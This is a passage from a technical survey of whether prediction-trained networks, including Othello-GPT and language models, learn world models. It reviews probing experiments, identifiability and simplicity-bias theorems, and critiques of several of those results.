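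The researchers then made the processes depend on one another in a way that the separate form cannot capture. Networks still learned the separate form first, even though it made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions later. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, the claim that training favours a simple form. But each process's belief corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its own next output, so the experiment did not test the hard case, in which the two do not correspond exactly.

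Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended this work to processes that respond to each other's outputs, which they call agents. Linear probes explained more than 99% of the variance in the beliefs about each of two agents. When the researchers replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way towards those the new belief implies. The method did not work for every process they tried.

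They also prove that any process with two output streams can be described as two interacting agents, so separate beliefs inside a network are not evidence that two agents produced the data.

### Beliefs in larger language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The language models had to learn each process from the prompt alone, and their predictions stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 tokens.

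At the best layer, linear probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the correct beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. The models therefore represented information beyond the next token, as in the smaller experiment.

These figures probably overstate how much of the belief came from tracking the hidden state. The researchers chose processes that the models predicted well. When they gave the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the previous letter, probes for the full process's beliefs still did surprisingly well in most families, so recent letters alone evidently reveal much of the belief.

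Editing the activations to encode a different belief changed the output to match it, while inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. But every belief includes the next-token probabilities, and those probabilities could have caused the change. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the information in a belief affects predictions beyond the next token, which is what would matter in the hard case.

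*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more realistic text. A language model wrote ordinary-looking passages while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text and probed it for the correct belief about the active direction.

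The probe explained 49% of the variance, compared with 41% on the same documents for a control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere. The control had also learned to recognise the eight directions, so only the difference of 8 percentage points reflects knowledge of how the hidden variable moves. Before the first change of direction, when that knowledge could not help, the two networks did equally well. The result supports the theory, but the effect is small and the evidence comes from a single preprint.

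### Concepts as the hidden variables of text

In these experiments the researchers knew the hidden variables because they had built them. For ordinary text, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both the context x and the next token y. Let c stand for one complete setting of all the concepts. The model is

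p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c).

The concepts may depend on one another in any way, but the context affects the next token only through them. Different settings may also produce the same text.

The main theorem states that, under further conditions, an optimal network's last layer satisfies

f(x) ≈ A ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every setting c. The network recovers beliefs about the concepts, in logarithmic form and mixed by a matrix A.

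The proof starts from Bayes' rule. For every setting c,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y).

Averaging both sides over c with weights p(c | y) leaves the left side unchanged. On the right, the first term becomes a constant for each token, the second becomes a weighted sum of the entries of ℓ(x), and the third is a remainder. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token turns the left side into log-odds, which are linear in f(x). With enough varied tokens, we can solve for f(x), and the result is linear in ℓ(x) apart from the remainder.

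### How strong the conditions are

To make the remainder small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that the tokens used in the proof imply similar beliefs about the concepts, both alone and combined with the context.

They describe these conditions as intuitive, but the last one is very demanding if it applies to every setting c, as their formula states. Subtracting the Bayes equation for a token y₀ from the one for y gives

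log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = log [p(y | c) / p(y₀ | c)] − (log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀)).

The condition makes the bracket on the right almost zero. The other term on the right does not contain x, so the log-odds of the two tokens must be nearly the same in every context. This is false for informative pairs of words. The odds of "left" against "right", for example, depend heavily on what came before. Liu and colleagues' explanation suggests that they intend the condition to cover only the settings relevant to the context. That is more plausible, but the remainder averages over all settings, so bounding it would then need a further argument.

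The coin fits their model of text, with the coin as the only concept, but it shows what can go wrong because heads and tails imply very different beliefs about the coin. An optimal last layer has to represent the log-odds of heads on the next toss.

| Heads minus tails | Belief in coin A | Log-odds of coin A | Log-odds of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
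| 2 | 0.941 | 2.77 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.16 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 6.93 | 1.38 |

The log-odds of the coin, the difference between the two entries of ℓ(x), grow without limit, while the log-odds of the next toss level off just below 1.39. No linear function of the log beliefs behaves like this, but the belief itself comes close. Shai and colleagues probe for the belief, which is a better target here than its logarithm.

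Liu and colleagues' experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem does. In simulations with binary concepts, a linear classifier identified the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables increased. This fits the idea that concepts are easier to recover when the text contains more information about its source.

For real language models, they used 27 word contrasts, each changing one concept, such as gender in "king" and "queen". For each contrast, they computed the difference between the words' representations and trained a linear classifier. Each classifier's direction lined up with the difference for its own contrast and hardly at all with the others, as the theory predicts. But both directions in each match come from the same words, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of coordinates are usually almost perpendicular, so many representations that the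 theorem does not describe would also pass this test.

### Linear properties that all equivalent predictors share

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) make no assumptions about what produces text. They ask which linear properties of one language model must hold in every other model with the same next-token probabilities. Unlike Roeder and colleagues, they do not require the models' representations to have the same number of coordinates or the token vectors to be sufficiently varied. They prove that the models agree up to a linear map in the part of the representation that affects the probabilities, and may differ arbitrarily in the rest.

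The central property is that a model represents a question about a text linearly. This means that its representation of the text and question together, in the part relevant to the answer, is a linear function of its representation of the text alone, plus a constant. For example, if the text is "The cube stood at the left edge." and the question is "Is the cube on the left?", a linear probe can predict the odds of "yes" from the representation of the text alone. If one model has this property, every equivalent model has it too, as long as the property depends only on the part of the representation that affects the next-token probabilities.

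This proviso excludes the hard case, in which the texts about the left and right edges have the same next-token probabilities. The relevant parts of their representations are then identical, and no linear map can turn them into different answers. The theorem therefore covers only questions whose answers affect the next-token probabilities. Exactly equal probabilities must be rare across a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so the information is often there in principle. But a fact that barely changes those probabilities also barely changes the loss at that position, so real training may not preserve it there.

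In many models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest", but an equivalent model has to preserve this only in the part of the differences that affects the probabilities. Within that part, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair of words are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other pair in every context. Marconato and colleagues note that meaningless strings of characters could also satisfy this condition, so parallel vectors do not by themselves imply a shared meaning.

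The theorems apply only to models that share a vocabulary. A softmax gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so a softmax model cannot exactly match a source that never produces certain sequences.

### Whether text gives access to the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 podcast that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. His claim relies on premises 2 and 3 of the general argument, that the right answers depend on the world and that a network that gives them must therefore carry information about it. The coin example supports this reasoning, since nobody can forecast the tosses well without tracking which coin is likely. But calling the result understanding also assumes premise 4, that the information takes a usable form.

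Emily Bender and Alexander Koller took the opposite position in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the people. But when the other urgently asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice, because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

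They dispute the version of premise 2 that recovery requires. Very different worlds can produce the same text, even if text depends on the world. Someone could draw balls from two urns and write "heads" for red and "tails" for blue, and with the right proportions the record would have the same probabilities as the coin tosses. No predictor could tell from the record whether it described coins or urns. Shai and colleagues similarly note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. At best, a predictor can recover the smallest set of distinctions that affect future text.

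The octopus thought experiment also challenges premise 5, since the octopus fails at a task outside the conversations it has heard. This prediction about behaviour now looks wrong, because language models trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange routinely give sensible advice about unfamiliar emergencies. But the argument about how words relate to things does not depend on such failures.

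The theorems do not settle that argument. Liu and colleagues recover concepts by assuming the link that Bender and Koller question, namely that concepts produce the text and that the text nearly determines them. Marconato and colleagues assume nothing about the source of the text, but their results only relate models to one another. Neither theorem can therefore show that a recovered variable refers to a cube or a coin.

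Under Li and colleagues' definition, a world model in the state sense does not need to establish reference by itself, because the researcher chooses the simplified picture of the world and so connects a hidden variable to a real coin. A network trained only on text can therefore meet this definition even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning. Experiments on Othello games, maps and orbits directly test whether particular networks do.

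## Why many tasks and a preference for simplicity can favour the world's own variables

Most of the recovery theorems so far rely on assumptions about the data, such as the shape of each class or how matched views differ. Zhang and colleagues assume very little about how the latent variables are distributed. Instead, they assume that the learner finds the simplest solution to its tasks, and they work out when that solution contains the latent variables. Of the theories covered here, theirs most directly addresses premise 4, that training favours encodings in which the variables take a simple form.

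### Degree as a measure of complexity

Zhang and colleagues treat every variable as a set of bits, each equal to 1 or −1. Suppose z₁ is 1 if an object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and z₂ is 1 if the object is red and −1 if it is blue. The product z₁z₂ is 1 for a red object on the left or a blue one on the right, and −1 otherwise.

Any function of bits can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of different bits, each with a coefficient. The function's degree is the number of bits in the largest product whose coefficient is not zero. For example, the function that gives 1 if the object is red or on the left, and −1 otherwise, is

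½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂,

so it has degree 2. Reporting the colour has degree 1, and so does any weighted sum of bits, however many bits it includes. If a function has several outputs, their degrees are added together.

The complexity of a solution is the sum of the degrees of its parts. A direct solution maps the image straight to the answer, so its complexity is just its own degree. For a solution with an encoder, the complexity is the degree of the encoder plus the degree of each head.

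As a small example, suppose an image consists of three bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the latent variables are z₁ = x₁x₂, z₂ = x₂x₃ and z₃ = x₃. An encoder that computes all three latent variables has complexity 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The table shows how much some tasks gain from this encoder.

| Task | Degree on the image bits | Degree on the latent variables | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
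| z₁z₃ = x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| z₂z₃ = x₂ | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| z₁z₂z₃ = x₁ | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The last two tasks only ask for a bit of the image, so the encoder makes them harder.

### One task favours a direct solution

If the only task is to report z₁, a direct solution has a total degree of 2 and a solution with the encoder has a total degree of 5 + 1 = 6. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single task, a direct solution never has the higher total degree. The degree of the combined function can't exceed the total degree of the encoder's outputs, so the encoder alone has at least as high a total degree as the direct solution.

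Many tasks can share one encoder, so its degree is counted only once. Suppose n different tasks each have degree 2 as functions of the image and degree 1 as functions of the latent variables. Direct solutions have a total degree of 2n, while solutions that share the encoder have a total degree of n + 5, which is lower when there are more than five tasks.

In general, computing one of d latent bits from the image has a complexity of at most d, so computing all of them has a total complexity of at most d². A shared encoder is therefore simpler overall once it reduces the tasks' total complexity by more than d². With 10 latent bits and a reduction of 2 per task, more than 50 tasks are enough. Fewer may be enough if the encoder's complexity is below the maximum.

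The limit of d² does not depend on the number of pixels. With d latent bits, only 2^d different images can occur, so for any d + 1 bits of the image, at least one combination of values never occurs. The product of those bits therefore equals a sum of shorter products on every image that does occur.

### Two representations of two variables

The argument so far shows only that using a representation can give a simpler solution than using none. To see which representation gives the simplest solution, compare an encoder that outputs (z₁, z₂) with one that outputs (z₁, u), where u = z₁z₂. In the object example, the first gives position and colour, and the second gives position and whether the object is either red and on the left or blue and on the right. Both encoders keep all the information, since z₂ = z₁u.

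| Task, with a, b, c and e as nonzero numbers | Degree on (z₁, z₂) | Degree on (z₁, z₁z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b z₁ + c z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| a + b z₁ + e z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| a + b z₁ + c z₂ + e z₁z₂ | 2 | 2 |

A task drawn at random from all possible tasks typically has four nonzero coefficients, so it has the same degree on both representations. Among the other tasks, the differences in degree cancel out. For example, the degrees of the 16 possible yes-or-no tasks on two bits add up to 24 on either representation.

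Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of latent bits. If tasks are sampled uniformly from all possible tasks, then as the number of tasks grows, their average complexity becomes the same under every representation that keeps all the information. The choice of representation only changes which tasks are simple. Training on such a sample would therefore recover the latent variables only up to an arbitrary invertible map, which is the weakest form of recovery.

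A slight preference for simple tasks breaks the tie. Zhang and colleagues draw a number k from 1 to d, giving every number a positive probability, and then draw a task uniformly from those with degree at most k in the true latent variables. With two latent bits and yes-or-no answers, k = 1 leaves six tasks: always yes, always no, and reporting z₁, z₂ or the opposite of either. Their degrees add up to 4 when the tasks are written in terms of (z₁, z₂), but 6 in terms of (z₁, z₁z₂).

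If k = 1 for a share p of the tasks, the average complexity per task is therefore lower by p/3 with the true variables. Even if p is 1%, the expected total reduction over 10,000 tasks is about 33, which is more than the complexity of any two-bit encoder. The main theorem proves that, for any number of latent bits, the simplest solution recovers every latent variable, up to order and sign, as the number of tasks grows without limit.

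Most of the tasks can still be complicated functions of the latent variables. Zhang and colleagues compare the result to the finding that language models often represent concepts as directions, because reordering bits and changing their signs are the simplest invertible changes to them.

### Training objectives as bundles of tasks

Few networks are trained on thousands of separately labelled tasks, but a single objective can amount to many tasks. Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in treating contrastive learning and next-token prediction this way. For a language model, predicting the log-odds of each pair of tokens from the text so far is a task. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 49,999 such tasks that don't follow from one another, whereas a classifier with three labels gives only two. In contrastive learning, the task for each candidate image is to judge how well it matches the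 current one.

The prediction task also changes with the preceding text. A good prediction requires addition after "7 + 5 =" and translation after "The French word for cheese is". This variety probably matters more than the size of the vocabulary, because many tokens define almost the same task. For example, the log-odds of "begin" against "stop" and of "start" against "stop" depend on nearly the same features of a text.

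The theory also matches real objectives only loosely because it allows a head to multiply latent bits, whereas the heads of these networks usually take only inner products. If the log-odds of two tokens depend on z₁z₂, the last layer must have a coordinate for that product, even if an earlier layer contains just z₁ and z₂. The theory is therefore easier to apply to an intermediate layer than to the last one.

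Plain reconstruction, in which the network outputs its own input, is a weak proxy task by this measure, because copying a bit has degree 1 and needs no representation. In the example with three image bits, the degrees add up to 3 for copying them, and to 5 + 6 = 11 for computing z₁, z₂ and z₃ and then rebuilding the image. Zhang and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that filling in hidden parts of an image works better, since the network can't copy a missing patch and knowing what the image shows may make the patch much simpler to predict.

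### Many tasks without a preference for simplicity

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without minimising complexity. It considers a network that uses noisy observations to answer many yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight boundary in the latent space the true state lies on.

The best possible answer is a probability, which depends on how far the estimated state is from the boundary. For example, a network that is 99% sure an object is to the left of a line places it further from the line than one that is 60% sure. If position and height are the latent variables, the distances from two non-parallel lines are enough to locate the object. With D latent variables, the boundaries must vary in all D dimensions. The paper proves that if the boundaries are random and far outnumber the latent variables, the network represents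 each variable along its own direction, at right angles to the others.

The assumption of straight boundaries largely takes the place of the preference for simplicity that Zhang and colleagues use. It excludes questions such as whether z₁z₂ is positive, and resembles the assumption of linear scores in the classification theorem of Reizinger and colleagues.

Earlier experiments had suggested the same thing. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) used artificial data to compare networks trained on one task with networks trained on several tasks through a shared encoder. Sharing an encoder seemed to encourage representations that keep the latent variables separate.

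### How architecture changes what is simple

Degree measures complexity by counting products of bits, but a real network may build its functions from other pieces. Zhang and colleagues model this by changing the basis, the set of building blocks whose sizes determine complexity. If the new blocks have the same degrees as the old ones, the recovery theorem still holds, but otherwise it can fail. For example, if an architecture makes z₁z₂ as simple as a single bit and z₂ as complex as a product of two, the simplest representation is (z₁, z₁z₂), even though the tasks are simple functions of z₁ and z₂.

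Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by fitting curves. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so it can follow a curve closely within its training range but continues in a straight line far beyond it. The researchers replaced half of the ReLU units with units that either pass on their input or square it.

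Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer networks on 50 random polynomials of each degree from 1 to 3, with 50,000 training points per network. Inputs ranged from −1 to 1 in training and from −2 to 2 in testing. The modified networks extrapolated much better on quadratic and cubic polynomials, and somewhat better on straight lines, which ordinary ReLU networks already handle fairly well. The improvement on curves is not surprising, since squaring is the operation needed to build these polynomials. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that training still had to select the suitable units, because half of them remained ReLUs.

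They also trained small transformers to predict the motion of a falling ball and of two colliding balls, using a million training sequences of 32 frames for each kind of motion. The networks received the first three frames and had to predict the rest. The balls in the test were larger and faster than any in training. For example, the falling ball's starting speed ranged from 1 to 4 in training and from 4.5 to 6 in the test. Both an ordinary transformer and one with the modified units had almost no error in training, but the modified one had a lower test error on both kinds of motion.

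These experiments are weak evidence for the recovery theorem. The motion networks received each ball's radius and coordinates as numbers, so they did not have to extract them from pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured prediction errors, not whether the networks represented latent variables such as speed, and they did not vary the number of tasks. They describe the experiments as small demonstrations. The results do support the claim that two networks can fit the training data equally well but extrapolate differently because of their building blocks.

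### A doubtful theorem about unfamiliar states

Zhang and colleagues also present a theorem on how a world model helps with unfamiliar data. In training, at most r of the d latent bits are −1, while in testing all combinations are equally likely. They compare this to testing a transformer on longer texts than it saw in training. The new task is to compute a product of more than r latent bits, and they assume that the world model simplifies it enough. According to the theorem, any direct solution of the lowest degree then has a mean squared error above 1 on the test data, while a solution built on the recovered latent variables has no error.

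The second claim does not seem to follow, because the head on top of the world model in the proof has degree at most r. Such a head can't equal a product of more than r bits in every state.

A small case shows the problem. Let there be three latent bits, of which at most one is −1 in training, and let the task be z₁z₂. The lowest-degree head that fits the training data is

z₁ + z₂ − 1.

This rule is right in all four training states, but when z₁ and z₂ are both −1 it gives −3 instead of 1. That happens in two of the eight possible states, so the mean squared error is 2 × 16/8 = 4. The preference for low degree leads to the wrong rule even though the network has the true latent variables. Premise 5, that a good representation serves new tasks, therefore needs other support.

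### Which bits are the world's own

The recovery theorem also has strong premises. It describes the solution with exactly the lowest total degree, and no one has shown that training finds that solution. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which several kinds of network are biased towards low-degree functions of bits, but this is not evidence that training minimises degree exactly.

Treating every variable as bits involves a choice that is easy to overlook, because computers can store the same number as bits in more than one way. For example, a position with four possible values, 0 to 3, needs two bits. If we write a 0 bit as 1 and a 1 bit as −1, the usual binary code gives bits z₁ and z₂. The Gray code, another standard code in which neighbouring positions differ by only one bit, gives z₁ and z₁z₂.

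These are the two representations compared earlier. The theorem distinguishes sharply between them, but an engineer might use either to store the same position. The position itself is

1.5 − z₁ − 0.5z₂,

which has degree 1 on the binary code and degree 2 on the Gray code. If the tasks mostly depend on the position as a number, the binary code is cheaper. If they mostly depend on a Gray-code bit, such as whether the object is in one of the two middle positions, the Gray code is cheaper.

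Under the theorem, the learner therefore recovers the variables in which the tasks are simple. These are the world's own variables only if the tasks are simple functions of them. This is plausible for much of language, since words such as "left" and "red" describe variables that people find useful. But then the preference for those variables comes partly from the people who wrote the text or chose the labels.

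### Tasks that ask for a latent variable

The theorem also requires that some tasks have degree 1. If answers are yes or no, the answer to such a task is either always the same or matches a single latent variable or its opposite. If answers are numerical, it can also be a weighted sum of latent variables. Either way, part of the training signal gives latent variables almost directly, which makes their recovery less surprising.

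Zhang and colleagues point out this limitation and give an example in which it matters. Suppose position, colour and shape are three latent bits z₁, z₂ and z₃. A rival encoder outputs

(z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃).

The rival encoder outputs the position, whether the colour goes with the position, and whether the shape goes with the position. The products of at most two of its outputs are the same as the products of at most two of the true variables, in a different order. So if k is always 2 or 3, the two encoders have the same average degree, and minimising degree can't distinguish them.

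They believe such ties are rare with more latent variables, and the same rival does fail with four if some tasks are drawn with k = 3, because the product of its last three outputs is z₁z₂z₃z₄, which has degree 4. But if every task has at most degree 2, the tie remains for any number of latent variables, because multiplying two outputs that share the factor z₁ cancels it. It seems plausible that in some scenes all the tasks concern pairs of variables.

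Even a very small share of degree-1 tasks is enough if the number of tasks is unlimited, and Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need them at all. Ordinary text also contains many degree-1 tasks, since people often name an object's colour or say where it is. The result is best read as showing how a few direct questions can organise the representation used for many indirect ones. This is useful, but it doesn't explain how a world model could emerge from indirect questions alone.

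### Shortcuts are simple too

A preference for simplicity can also favour a shortcut, such as identifying a ball by the grass behind it. The theory of Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers only solutions that are right in every state that can occur, so a few balls on tables are enough to rule out the shortcut. Ordinary training tolerates some errors and can therefore still learn it.

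Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when it should. They treat learning as compression, in which the learner wants the shortest total description of its rule and of the labels that the rule doesn't predict. For N examples, the part of the cost that depends on the rule is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible prediction.

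Suppose that the shape determines the label, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the shape rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the background rule. The background leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so the shape rule gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels after 1,000/0.29, or about 3,500, examples. If the background matches the label 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples.

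More data can also lead a network to rely on a worse feature. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each picture had a colour that was easy to use but unreliable, and a small watermark that predicted the label very well, but only once the network had memorised many patterns. In one setting, the preference for simplicity led networks to rely on colour when they had little data, and they used the digit's shape only when they had more. In another, the same preference kept them relying on shape until they had enough data to learn the watermarks, which would be useless in a new collection.

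Across their experiments, the predicted and observed amounts of data at the switch had a correlation of 0.976. The prediction depended partly on the networks themselves, because Marty and colleagues estimated a feature's complexity from how much data a network needed to learn it. They also note that real networks change gradually from one feature to another, and that their theory covers only rules that use separate features.

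What counts as simple can even depend on the size of a signal. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a linear learner with two inputs. One has strength β_c and always agrees with the label, and the other has strength β_s and agrees with it in a share α of the examples. The learner tends to follow the unreliable input when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

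If α is 95%, the unreliable input only has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the reliable one. In simulations on artificial data, the learner's behaviour changed where this condition predicts. Both inputs are equally simple as functions, so a preference for low degree would not favour either.

The training algorithm matters as well. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at more even rates. The networks had to recognise handwritten digits in pictures with an extra pixel that hinted at the answer in training but not in the test. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint because it concentrated on the digit, but when the pixel was bright, it concentrated on the pixel and Muon did better. The preference for simplicity therefore depends partly on the training algorithm, which makes it a less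 secure basis for premise 4.

Training on many tasks may offer some protection against shortcuts, since a green background helps a model name an object's shape but not judge its size or distance. However, each task can have its own shortcut, and these results do not guarantee that the shortcuts together are more complex than a shared world model.

### World models recovered from behaviour

A theorem about agents also relies on many tasks, but it assumes competence instead of a preference for simplicity. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reach enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They use "world model" in the dynamics sense, to mean an approximation of the probability that an action in one state leads to another.

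The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state. It can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

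The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate probabilities in its environment. Suppose a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent has to make ten attempts and can choose between two goals, "at most r successes" and "more than r successes". Its first action reveals which goal it chose. If r is 6, more than r successes has a probability of 65%, so an ideal agent chooses that goal. If r is 7, at most r successes has a probability of 62%, so the agent chooses that goal instead. It switches at 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.7 for the step's probability of success.

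For a true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With P = 0.7 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one with a failure rate of one half. If the agent only has to bring about the right next state, its behaviour needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. So a task that only concerns the next state is not enough, much as a single task was not enough in the theory of Zhang and colleagues.

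Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to reach deeper goals, the recovered probabilities became more accurate, at about the rate given by the formula. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The failure rate must then be below one half. In the proof for hidden states, an optimal agent needs the transition probability only for its first choice, which is between two goals, and can move entirely at random after that. Cifuentes also shows that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If goals refer only to what the agent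 observes, and every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

### Recoverable but not readable

A model recovered from an agent's behaviour need not exist in a readable form inside the agent. An agent could be a huge table that lists an action for every goal and every history. One could work out the transition probabilities by querying the table with many goals, but the recovery algorithm would have to compute them by combining entries, since no single entry contains one. Such an agent would not meet Li and colleagues' requirement of a simple readout.

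Richens and colleagues rightly point out that if the agent's behaviour contains the model, its activations must too, since they determine the behaviour. This is premise 3, that a successful network has the necessary information, and it does not establish premise 4. They also state that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

The original theorem also does not show that an agent can extract latent variables from raw data, because the agent receives the state directly. An encoder would have to turn pixels into variables such as position and colour before the theorem applied. Zhang and colleagues address this step, but they need the preference for low degree to do so.

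Behaviour can also reveal too little about what an agent represents, because an agent with an accurate model of its environment may still plan badly. Richens and colleagues accept that their algorithm could miss such a model, and that a probe of the agent's activations might find it.

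## How trained networks are tested and what the tests have found

The recovery theorems describe networks that reach the lowest possible loss on data of a particular kind. Real networks do not reach that loss, and nobody knows whether real data are of that kind, so only experiments can show what a given network has learned. Researchers read variables from its representation with a probe, edit the representation, compare its behaviour after different inputs that lead to the same state, or train it briefly on a new task. These tests are listed roughly in order of how hard they are to pass by accident, and some networks have passed a weaker test but failed a stronger one.

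### What to compare a probe with

A linear probe can succeed because of what the network learned, but also because of what was already in the data or what the probe itself can learn.

A probe on 512 coordinates has 513 adjustable numbers, counting the constant, so it can usually fit any values to 513 examples. Researchers therefore score probes on new examples, but even that is not always enough. Suppose someone flips a coin for each of 500 city names and trains a probe to predict the results from a network's representations of sentences containing the names. If the test sentences contain the same names, the probe can learn which result goes with each name, even though the network can't have represented coin flips made after its training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced such control tasks in 2019. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones provides little evidence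 about the network.

The other baselines are the raw input and an untrained copy of the network. Probes often beat chance on the untrained copy because it scrambles its input but keeps much of the information.

### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc.

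Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. When the training games left out one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

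The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the share of squares that each probe misclassified at its best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so judged by that probe, Othello-GPT had hardly learned the board. The nonlinear probe recovered the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games but did badly on the untrained network, so its accuracy could not have come from the probe alone.

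Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probe failed because it had the wrong target. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine" or "yours"), instead of whether it is black or white. Let b be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The network's variable is b × p, and the colour is that variable times p. A linear probe can't multiply two variables together, so it can't find the colour even if both are present. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty classified 99.6% of squares correctly at its best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe for colour.

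They report at most 37% accuracy for a probe on an untrained network, but this baseline is doubtful because always guessing the most common state of each square gives 61.8%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues report a more believable baseline, in which a linear probe for colour on an untrained network got about 73% of squares right. The 99.6% result is far above that too.

The choice between b and b × p is the same as that between z₂ and z₁z₂ in the theory of Zhang and colleagues, where the learner recovers whichever variables make its tasks simple. In Othello the task favours b × p, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" or "yours". A researcher who tested only for black and white, which most people would consider the world's own variables, would have missed an almost perfect linear representation.

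Othello-GPT fits Li and colleagues' state-sense definition of a world model well. A linear map can recover the board from the network's activations, no linear function of the moves gives the owners of the discs, and one can't simply read the board off the output, which consists of likely moves. Researchers can also list all the latent variables, which is possible in few other cases, because the board and the player to move are the whole state of the game.

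### Places and dates in language models

Language models are harder to judge because their training text already contains much of what the probes find. Barenholtz compared Llama-2 with static word vectors and found similar results for dates and places. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 had explained 79% to 84% of the variance in the year historical figures died, compared with 42% to 57% for the static vectors.

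A probe can score well at predicting where places are even if the network has not learned a map. About 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, so a predictor given only the name of each place's country would explain about 96% of the variance. Barenholtz therefore also measured how well each probe ordered places within a country and how well it did on a continent missing from its training data.

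| Representation | Variance in latitude explained | Correlation within countries | Variance explained on missing continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| static word vectors (GloVe) | 47% | 0.06 | −52% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 76% | 0.20 | −31% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 88% | 0.35 | −22% |

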